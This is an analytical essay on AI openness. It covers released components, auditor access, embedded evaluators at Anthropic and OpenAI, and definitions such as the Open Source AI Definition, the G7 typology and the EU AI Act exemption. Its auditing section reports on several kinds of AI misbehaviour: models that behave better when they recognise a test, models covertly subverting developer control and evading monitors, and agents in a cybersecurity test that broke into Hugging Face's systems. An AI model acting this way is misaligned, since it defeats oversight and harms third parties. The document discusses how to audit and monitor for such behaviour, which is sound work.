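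People can adapt a model to a new task through an interface alone, by rewriting its instructions or giving it different tools. If that fails, they have to fine-tune the model, which requires either the weights and a licence that allows modification, or a provider that will do the training for them. The developer's original training code is less useful, because general-purpose fine-tuning software works with many models. An open evaluation environment helps anyone who uses reinforcement learning. Relying on a provider is easier but riskier, because the provider can close its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing.

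To keep using a model without its provider, people need their own copy of the weights, the deployment code, suitable hardware and a licence that the developer cannot end. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists lasting access to the same version among the benefits of running a model locally. Training data and training code aren't necessary, but they help if users later want to train a successor on newer text.

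### What auditors can learn from queries

A safety audit tests a claim about a system's risks, and the access it requires depends on the claim. If a developer says that its model refuses to explain how to make nerve agents, an auditor can check by asking the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this "black-box" access, in which the auditor sees only outputs, is the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can use the same test on models of any design, repeat it as often as they like, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access.

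Repetition cannot rule out rare failures. Suppose an auditor runs *n* test conversations and sees no failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate *p* that fits this result solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean conversations, the auditor can conclude that the model fails less than about once in 1,000. A service with a million conversations a day could still produce nearly 1,000 failures daily.

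The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this as an advantage of black-box audits, but later work has weakened the assumption. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI found that a model's awareness of evaluation affects its behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of tests and still behave badly in ordinary use. Queries through an ordinary interface test the provider's filters along with the model.

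### What activations and fine-tuning add

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the best-known case against relying on queries. An auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which prompts might cause a failure, and often cannot tell why one did. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the probability of a forbidden answer, and so search for failures systematically. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how the developer had trained and deployed the model, and argued that technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the risk of leaks low.

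An auditor who can read and change a model's activations can check whether the model behaves better when it recognises a test. The auditor records activations during obvious tests and ordinary requests, finds the pattern that distinguishes the two, and reruns the tests with that pattern removed. If the model misbehaves more often, the original results were probably too favourable. The auditor also has to remove random patterns of the same size for comparison, because any interference with a model's activations can disturb its behaviour.

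Fine-tuning helps to distinguish what a model can do from what it will do. Queries to the released version of gpt-oss, for example, would have understated its knowledge of biology, because the model refused to answer some of the questions. An auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights to fine-tune a model or record its activations, since a developer can let auditors do both on its own servers.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Casper, report that outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities still often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They propose a common way to describe levels of access, so that readers can tell how much an evaluator could examine.

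### What documents and staff add

Some safety claims concern the company as much as the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught this incident, which happened much earlier in development. The danger also depended on procedures that nobody can learn about by querying a model, such as which agents OpenAI monitored and how its staff responded to alarms.

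Apollo Research is now checking four claims inside OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

A customer with an API key could investigate only the claim about tests. To check the claim about training, an auditor needs the training data and earlier checkpoints. Checking the claim about internal use requires records of what the company's own agents did. Checking the claim about detection requires the monitoring system and the model's unedited reasoning.

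To review a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A year later, it had enough evidence to question a specific judgement by the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For a related study, Anthropic gave METR test scores of unreleased models and let it interview researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

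Auditors with deep access still need time to use it. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged significantly less reliable than human researchers. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) calls the resulting study incomplete. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the criticism is based on the researchers' own account.

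### Deep access without publication

Developers can give auditors this access without giving it to the public. Government institutes test some models before release, as UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, did with Kimi K3. Anthropic lists both institutes among the outside organisations that have tested its models. However, the institutes depend on the developer's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that the decision caused concern in the British government.

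Secure research access lets outsiders study material that a company could not publish, such as its customers' conversations. Anthropic let METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford analyse about 250,000 Claude conversations through a tool designed to protect users' privacy. The researchers chose their own questions, and Anthropic published the aggregate data. The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its usage policies.

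Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes this arrangement as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

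OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. The terms differ a good deal:

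| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, since October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests, records and safety documents |
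| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything it considers technically infeasible, a security risk or its intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access, unless it grants a request |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

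Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to treat the METR team like colleagues. Anthropic withholds the model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share it when an assessment really requires it.

OpenAI's programme falls short of its September promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal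 messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Who chooses the auditors

Critics object that the developer decides which evaluators get access. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and says this lets it check for security problems and conflicts of interest. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing against commercial ties of this kind. A company can also end a voluntary programme, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften their criticism.

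Developers answer that they cannot open everything to everyone. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Each organisation with access is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

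The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit access to a few people, but not to let the developer choose them. A public body could choose the auditors and hold them to the same security rules. Anthropic's refusal to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 suggests that the public body would need legal powers to do so.

Secrecy also makes an audit less convincing to people who were not part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the company's speed would give others a roadmap for going faster. He acknowledged that commercial sensitivity was also a reason, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

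Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the evidence itself should be public because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Her argument is strongest for cases like METR's study, where much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to accept METR's interpretation without seeing the alternatives. Readers can rely more on an auditor's word about a narrow factual matter, such as whether a company monitored all its agents on a given day.

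### Rebuilding a model and comparing models

Rebuilding a model requires its training data, training code and enough computing power. The finished weights help people check the result but aren't necessary. An interface helps much less, because distillation through it may produce a model with similar abilities but doesn't repeat the original training.

To compare models fairly, a tester must be able to query every model and give each the same tasks, limits and scorer, but doesn't need weights or training code. The tester must also take care with the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Logs help outsiders check for cheating, downloaded weights guarantee that the model hasn't changed since the test, and training data shows whether the model was trained on the questions.

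If the tester keeps some tasks secret to prevent contamination, no competitor should see more of them than the others. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems broke that condition.

### Why an available component may be unusable

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between making a component available and making it accessible, meaning that people can use it. They divide accessibility into three parts. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run or store a component. Technical usability covers the software and interfaces that let people work with it. Utility is whether it does what they need, such as a model handling their language or processing images.

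They compared two open-weight and two closed models that led a Stanford ranking in early 2025. The prices are from that time:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Downloadable | Downloadable | Closed | Closed |
| Processors for local use | 12 H100s | 8 H200s | Not possible | Not possible |
| Approximate cost of processors | $300,000 | $256,000 | None for the user | None for the user |
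| API price per million input tokens | $5 | $0.27 | $10 | $3 |
| API price per million output tokens | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |

For the price of the processors that run DeepSeek V3, a customer could have bought about 230 billion output tokens from its API, more than most individuals would ever need. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also cheaper to query than Llama, even though its weights were closed. Solaiman said in her talk that the four models were quite similar in utility and that most were available through an API, either the developer's own or another host's. She is right about everyday use, but someone who wanted to keep a model after its provider retired it needed one of the two that could be downloaded.

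Published code can be just as hard to use if it depends on a library that only the developer has, because outsiders can read it but cannot run it. Accessibility also helps people with bad intentions. Solaiman gives the example of a man who used ChatGPT to plan an attack before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025. She attributes this to an interface that people without technical skills can use, rather than to the model itself.

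### When a release does not have the intended effect

In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) analysed 98 concepts of openness from many academic fields, including open surgery and open science. They found that scholars define openness by the properties of a thing, the actions it permits or the effects people want from it. In AI, downloadable weights and an MIT licence are properties of a release, running and modifying the model are actions, and independence from a large company is an effect.

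In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) use "failure of openness" for cases where the properties do not lead to the actions, or the actions do not lead to the effects. They imagine an organisation that releases the weights, code and training data of a language model for a minority dialect, hoping that local schools and developers will adapt the model and gain more control over their own technology.

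The release has all the right properties, but the speakers may be unable to afford the hardware needed to modify the model, or may not know that "open source" means they are allowed to. Local institutions that do adapt the model may lack the money and staff to maintain it. They would then depend on the organisation that built it, although the release was meant to make them independent.

Paris and Rismani take this approach from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system. For example, a car's brakes and its self-driving software can each work correctly and still cause a crash together. They argue that assessors should likewise judge a release's openness by who will use it, what rules and prejudices those users face, what they understand about it, who controls its parts, and whether they can keep using it for years.

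Their criticism of checklists is fair, but the dialect model is fictional and they offer no way to measure the conditions they list. If openness included all of them, the same files could be open in one country and closed in another, and a change in chip prices could alter a model's status overnight. It is more practical to record what the developer released and then ask separately what prevents a particular group from using it. The last column of this table lists common obstacles for each purpose:

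| Purpose | Necessary | Helpful | What may still prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | A public interface, or weights with deployment code and hardware | A simple app, a choice of hosts | Price, poor support for the user's language |
| Adaptation to a new task | An interface for new instructions; for fine-tuning, weights and permission to modify them, or a provider's service | Open environments with scorers | Too little memory, skill or suitable data |
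| Continued use without the provider | Downloaded weights, deployment code, hardware and a lasting licence | Training code and data, documentation | No staff to maintain the system |
| Safety auditing | Queries for claims about outputs; records and staff for claims about training or internal use | Activations, fine-tuning, unedited reasoning | Too little time, heavy redaction, the developer's refusal |
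| Rebuilding the model | Training data, training code with settings, computing power | Final weights, checkpoints, logs, filtering code | Cost |
| Comparing models fairly | Queries to every model, with the same tasks, limits and scorer and a suitable harness | Logs, fixed weights, training data | Contamination, unannounced changes to a model |

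## Definitions and scales of AI openness compared

People who know what they want to do with a model can check whether its developer has released the components they need. Buyers, journalists and legislators often want a general label instead, and several groups have tried to supply one. Basdevant and colleagues sort the early attempts into those that place a model on a gradient, those that give it a score, and those that classify it as open or closed. The schemes also differ in which components they count and how they treat licences, so a model can qualify as open under one scheme but not another.

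### Gradients and component lists

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the generative AI systems of 2018 to 2022 on six steps:

1. Fully closed: only the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
2. Staged release: the developer releases the system in parts over a planned period.
3. Hosted access: people use it through an app or website that runs on the developer's servers.
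4. API access: people send it requests from their own programs and can sometimes fine-tune it.
5. Downloadable: people can obtain the weights, but the developer withholds other components, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: anyone can obtain every component.

The gradient has separate steps for hosted access and API access, so it distinguishes GPT-6 Astra from a model that a company uses only internally. Schemes limited to downloadable models don't make this distinction. The staged release step fits the gradient less well because it describes timing rather than a kind of access. Solaiman put GPT-2 on that step because of its original release, although by 2023 anyone could download the full model. Leaks can also disrupt a staged release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after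 12 days.

Once people can download a model's weights, only the last step of Solaiman's gradient takes account of its code and data. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 would both count as "downloadable", even though only Prime Intellect published its training code and environments. Solaiman acknowledges that the gradient leaves out such details.

Basdevant and colleagues chose to describe systems by their components instead of ranking them. Their framework, which came out of a meeting of more than 40 people in February 2024, lists the components of a model, the further components of a complete system (such as its API and system instructions), and the documentation, safeguards and licences that can apply to any of them. Evaluation data and evaluation code have separate entries. So do the exact prompts of a test, because even spacing and capitalisation can change a model's score.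 People can use the framework to describe a release in detail, but it deliberately sets no requirements for calling a system open. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, published two years after the meeting, still lists what meaningful openness requires among the questions up for discussion.

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also give each component its own spectrum, but they are writing for regulators. Their earlier draft set out a matrix with six groups of components: data, weights, source code, documentation and operating records, infrastructure, and governance and safety mechanisms. Even three levels for each group would give 729 combinations. They compare their approach to telephone regulation, in which authorities made the dominant companies share certain parts of their networks with competitors but let them keep control of other parts. A regulator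 could likewise demand a model's documentation and leave the weights closed.

The draft also names five levels for whole systems, from "fully open" to "fully closed", which brings back the single scale that Nobel and colleagues wanted to replace. Its "partially open" level, for example, could include both a model with only its weights public and one with everything public except its sensitive training data.

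### Schemes that set requirements

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, use "completeness" for how many components a developer releases and "openness" for whether the licences allow unrestricted use. The framework has 17 components, one of which is a configuration file that lists the others. Each class includes the requirements of the class below it:

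| Class | Required components, apart from the configuration file |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and the data (a model card and a data card) |
| II, Open Tooling | Also training code, inference code, evaluation code and evaluation data |
| I, Open Science | Also a research paper, the datasets, the code that prepared them and intermediate checkpoints |

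A release does not qualify for a class if even one required component is missing or has a restrictive licence. White and colleagues therefore refuse to call the multilingual model BLOOM open, although Solaiman placed it on the "fully open" step. Its developers published all the components, but the licence restricts what people may do with the model.

The rule has some odd results. A developer that published its weights, code and training data but not the data card would get no class, while one that published only the model's architecture code, the final weights and the required documents under open licences could reach Class III. A developer with a restrictive licence on its training code could also gain a class by withdrawing the code, because the lower classes allow missing components more readily than restrictively licensed ones. The classes are based on developers' own reports, and outsiders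 who disagree can only file a dispute.

The framework exempts training data from its licensing requirements. Class I requires developers to release the datasets, but accepts any licence or none, because most of the text in them is under copyright and developers have no right to license it.

The Open Source AI Definition has no classes. The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024 after two years of work, as BigDATAwire (2024) reported. The text from the Open Source Initiative starts by applying the four freedoms of free software (to use, study, modify and share) to AI systems. People can exercise these freedoms only if they have the system in the preferred form for making modifications. For machine learning, that form has three parts:

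- the parameters, including the weights
- the complete code for training and running the system, including any code for filtering data and for validation and testing
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data information has to cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It also has to list any data available publicly or from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. The same requirements apply to anything called "open source weights". OpenAI did not release the training code for gpt-oss, so gpt-oss falls outside the definition even though the Open Source Initiative has approved its Apache 2.0 licence for software.

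BigDATAwire called the lack of a requirement to publish the data a gap that someone would eventually have to fill. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* requires more than the definition does. It divides training data into four classes: data the developer may redistribute, data the public can inspect, data others can obtain or buy, and data nobody may share, such as medical records. It says developers must share the data they may legally redistribute. The definition itself asks only for a description and lists, so a company that owned all its training data could apparently describe it, keep it secret and still comply.

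The Open Source Initiative accepts a description of the training data in place of the data itself, partly so that medical models can qualify as open source. With a good enough description of one hospital's data, another hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients' records, but someone without patient records would struggle to build an equivalent system.

When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, five passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM and two others would probably have passed with different licences. The Open Source Initiative does not treat these results as certification and does not plan to review individual systems, so nobody is responsible for settling disputes about new models.

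The G7 typology combines firm requirements with a spectrum. Digital and technology ministers from the G7 countries approved the document, *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*, in Paris on 29 May 2026. It is not binding. The Open Source Initiative (2026) helped to draft it over three months. The text names five elements that determine openness: use restrictions, weights, deployment code, training code and training data. It arranges them in four tiers, all of which require the developer to release the weights and deployment code free of charge:

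| Tier | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Required | Required in full |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Required | Required, or a detailed description where sharing is legally or technically impossible |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use | Not required | Not required |

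The G7's "Open Source AI" is stricter than the Open Source Initiative's definition on one point. A company that kept its data secret only to hinder competitors would not meet the G7's definition, because it could share the data. Read literally, the G7's top tier is also stricter than the Linux Foundation's Class I, since it requires the open source licence to cover the training data. A developer that published copyrighted web pages without a licence could reach Class I but not the G7's top tier.

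The lower tiers are broad. Kimi K3 is Weights Available AI because of its hosting clause. gpt-oss and MiMo-V2.6-Pro are both Open Weights AI, although Xiaomi also published a reinforcement learning program and about 7,000 training tasks, which the tier does not reflect.

### The European index

The European Open Source AI Index judges individual models, which the Open Source Initiative declines to do. It grew out of research at Radboud University in the Netherlands. As part of that research, *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) distinguished 14 dimensions of openness, ranging from training data and documentation to licences and methods of access. A forerunner from 2023 rated components as open, partly open or closed. Basdevant and colleagues list access through an API among its criteria, but no tests.

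The European Open Source AI Index treats openness as a matter of degree across many dimensions. It contrasts Llama, which has little open besides its weights, with Ai2's much more open OLMo. But even a separate entry for each dimension can still hide large differences. The index recognises four ways to disclose training data: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. It accepts any of the four as satisfactory, so a developer that publishes only a list of sources can meet the same standard as one that publishes the full dataset.

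### What the schemes cover

| Scheme | Interface | Weights | Code | Training data | Evaluation environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman's gradient | Yes, as two steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published results only |
| Model Openness Framework | No | Yes | Yes | For Class I | Evaluation code, data and results |
| Columbia Convening framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Evaluation code, data and prompts |
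| Open Source AI Definition | No | Yes | Yes | Description required | Testing code, as part of the code |
| Matrix of Nobel and colleagues | Not as a separate component | Yes | Yes | Yes | Benchmarks, as part of the data |
| European Open Source AI Index | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not among its forerunner's criteria |
| G7 typology | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes | Testing code, as part of the training code |

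All seven schemes cover weights, code and data in some form. The G7 text does not list interfaces or evaluation environments, but it introduces its list with "including but not limited to", so developers can describe them too. There is also good reason to leave interfaces out of a definition of open models, because an interface is a service that the provider controls, and a company should not be able to earn a better label for its model by selling subscriptions.

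The G7's treatment of tests is harder to justify. Its glossary puts "validation and testing code" under training code, and its definition of training data covers only data used for training. A developer could therefore publish the program that runs a test, keep the questions and answers secret, and still reach the top tier, even though outsiders could not check its scores. A developer that published all its tests but withheld the rest of its training code would get no credit for the tests, because its model would still be Open Weights AI.

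White and colleagues go further and require developers to publish in full any benchmark they built themselves. For widely available standard benchmarks, developers need only give the name and version. These rules make results easier to check, but they leave no place for a held-out set. Although secrecy is a defect in a description of how a model was made, it can be the reason a test result is worth having. Xiaomi, for example, would have to publish its in-house benchmarks to bring MiMo-V2.6-Pro closer to Class II, and other developers could then train on them.

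### Why a single score misleads

A score seems to combine the detail of a component list with the convenience of a label. Suppose an assessor gives each component 0 points if it is closed, 1 if it is restricted and 2 if it is open, and counts an interface as open when anyone may sign up for it. Two systems get these points:

| System | Interface | Weights | Code | Evaluation environments | Total |
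|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A and B have equal totals, but they are useful to different people. Anyone can query A, but only the company can run it. B has a restricted interface, but people can download and keep the model.

An assessor who thinks that public access matters most might double the points for the interface. A then gets 6 and B gets 5. If the assessor doubles the points for the weights instead, A stays at 4 and B rises to 6. Neither developer has changed anything. In general, if *i*, *w* and *e* are the importance of the interface, the weights and the environments, the difference between the systems is

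score of A − score of B = *i* − 2*w* + *e*

Code does not affect the ranking because both systems have the same entry for it. A comes first whenever *i* + *e* is greater than 2*w*. The values of *i*, *e* and *w* depend on what the reader wants to do, not on any fact about either system.

Some comparisons need no such choice. If a system C had the points 1, 0, 1 and 0, A would be at least as open on every component and more open on two, so it could never score lower than C, whatever importance each component was given. B would also rank above C. Four components with three levels each give 81 possible profiles and 3,240 pairs of different profiles. One profile is at least as open as the other on every component in only 1,215 of these pairs (37.5%). In the rest, the ranking depends on the importance an assessor gives each component. Developers do not choose profiles at random, so the share of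 clear cases among real systems may well be higher.

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* scores models out of 18, then converts the score to a scale of 100. A model gets 3 points for access if its weights are open, 2 if they are closed but an API is available, 1 if the API limits which tokens users can see, and 0 if it has neither open weights nor an API. Its licence can earn up to 3 more, but a model with closed weights or a ban on commercial use gets no licence points. The remaining points are for data and methods.

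On access and licence together, a downloadable model for non-commercial use gets 3 points and a closed model with a full API gets 2. This difference is worth less than 6 points out of 100, but a researcher who needs to record a model's activations can do so only with the downloadable model, and a company that wants to sell a product could use only the closed one. Artificial Analysis (2025) acknowledges that openness involves trade-offs and that no score is best for every situation. It also publishes the scores for each part, which are more useful than the total.

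White and colleagues chose classes over a calculated index for their framework, partly because classes show developers which components to publish next. In the guide to the European index, Kalra warns that a uniform approach to weighting can mislead, since scientists need data and training code, while musicians care more about rights and attribution. She nevertheless concludes that full scientific openness serves all of them best. This is hard to reconcile with her view that controlled internal transparency is safer than full publication for security-critical systems.

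### Open-washing

Open-washing means presenting a model as more open than it is. Some companies call a model open source even though its licence restricts use, which was the Open Source Initiative's complaint about Llama. Others put a permissive licence on one component and let customers assume the rest is available too. Kalra uses the term for models with open licences whose developers keep the training data or code secret.

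In August 2025, the European Open Source AI Index accused Proton of setting a new record for open-washing with its assistant Lumo. The Index traces the practice back to 2018, when Google's language model BERT appeared under the label "open source". Companies have a legal as well as a commercial incentive to open-wash, because the EU's AI Act treats open source models more leniently. The Index warns that a company might use an open source licence for a single part of a model and then claim the Act's exemption.

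Open-washing means claiming more openness than a release provides, so assessors have to compare the claim with the release. A company that publishes only the weights and announces "weights under Apache 2.0, no training data" is not open-washing, because it has misled nobody, even if its model would score poorly on every scale.

### A firm line or a spectrum

The case for a yes-or-no definition is strongest where people have to make a decision. A contract that allows only open source software works because lawyers can look up the licence on a list. If the contract asked for software that was "largely open", the parties could argue about every program. Similarly, courts could use an openness score to apply a legal exemption only if the law set a minimum score, and that minimum would itself be a yes-or-no definition. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and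 colleagues, 2025) studies the definition as a regulator's choice that affects developers' economic incentives.

A spectrum also lets companies use the word "open" for restricted releases. The G7 avoids the word in the name "Weights Available AI", but it still places models with restricted licences on its spectrum of AI openness. A company could truthfully say that such a model has "a degree of openness" and rely on customers to assume that it is open. White and colleagues hold, as the open source movement always has, that a licence is either open or not.

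A single verdict on a whole system, however, groups together models that differ in important ways. Neither gpt-oss nor GPT-6 Astra is open source under the Open Source AI Definition, but anyone can download gpt-oss, change it and keep it permanently, while OpenAI can withdraw Astra. A hospital that needed to keep patient records in the building could not tell from the verdict which of the two models would let it do so.

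The G7's advice deals with this problem better than its tiers do. Anyone who describes an AI system as open should, at a minimum, state which components are available and whether restrictions apply. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, such a statement might read: "The weights are available under the MIT licence; the reinforcement learning program and about 7,000 tasks are published; other training code, most training data and in-house benchmarks are withheld." A buyer, a researcher and a lawyer could each find the part that concerns them.

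Assessing each component separately keeps most of the advantages of a yes-or-no definition. Whether the public can download a file is a yes-or-no question, and so is whether its licence permits use for any purpose. A contract can set one requirement for the weights and another for the training code. Lawmakers who want to reward open source AI as a whole still have to decide which components to require, but they can list them explicitly instead of relying on the term "open source" to imply them.

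Some recent proposals use a definition and a scale together. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the EU make the Open Source AI Definition a minimum condition for funding and use the Model Openness Framework to reward developers who go beyond it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026), a United Nations University report, recommends the same framework for judging whether an AI system is open enough to count as a digital public good. That label is for open technology that supports the UN's development goals. When the report appeared, no AI system had been formally recognized as a digital public good.

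RedMonk argues that no single definition of open source AI can satisfy both sides of the dispute over training data, and expects the market to settle the question of terms instead. In RedMonk's view, the G7 has in effect replaced "open source AI" with "open weights", even though two of the G7's tiers keep the older term. None of the leading models RedMonk surveyed met either of those tiers. The firm sees a precedent in 1998, when "open source" came into use partly because newcomers took "free software" to mean software that cost nothing.

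RedMonk is probably right about usage, because "open weights" describes what most companies release. RedMonk also hopes that a separate term will protect "open source" from being applied to models with restricted licences or secret data. That may work, but companies are already using the new term loosely. Moonshot calls Kimi K3 "open weight", and Meta put the word "Open" in the name of Muse Spark Open, although both licences require larger hosting companies to get the developer's agreement. Under the G7 typology, both models are Weights Available AI.

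## What laws and policies attach to each component

The seven schemes compared above are voluntary. The EU's AI Act has its own legal test for open source models, which depends mainly on the weights and their licence. The US government has dealt with cases as they arose, and its strongest measure of 2026 restricted access to an interface.

### The European exemption

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as large language models that can do many kinds of task. Its rules for their providers have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

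- keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request
- give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

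Providers of open source models are exempt from both documentation duties and don't need a representative. They qualify if the licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, and if they publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use. They don't have to publish training code, training data or tests. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on these rules that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

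The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, justify the exemption partly because a model with public weights is already highly transparent. Recitals are not legally binding but indicate what legislators intended, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024). The transparency argument is weak for the training process, because the weights reveal little about it. The other justification, that open models help research and economic growth, is a better reason to spare their developers paperwork.

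### Which licences qualify

The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users or for particular commercial uses. Charging for the model or offering it only on the provider's own website with advertisements also disqualifies it. The Commission treats collecting personal data like payment, unless the provider needs the data only to keep the model secure. Optional paid support is acceptable.

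The Commission is more lenient about safety restrictions than the open source movement. A licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. A provider may also verify users' identities before download, but may not refuse them because of their country of origin. A model can therefore be open source under the AI Act and still fail the Open Source Initiative's test.

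The results for three models from earlier sections are as follows:

| Model | Weights public | Licence | Exempt from the documentation duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Yes | MIT | Yes, unless it has systemic risk |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Kimi K3 License | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | None for the weights | No |

MiMo-V2.6-Pro gets the same relief as Olmo 3, although Ai2 also published Olmo's training data and all its training code. Kimi K3 does not qualify because larger hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 are excluded for similar reasons. GPT-6 Astra does not qualify because OpenAI keeps the weights private, and cheaper or easier API access would not make it eligible.

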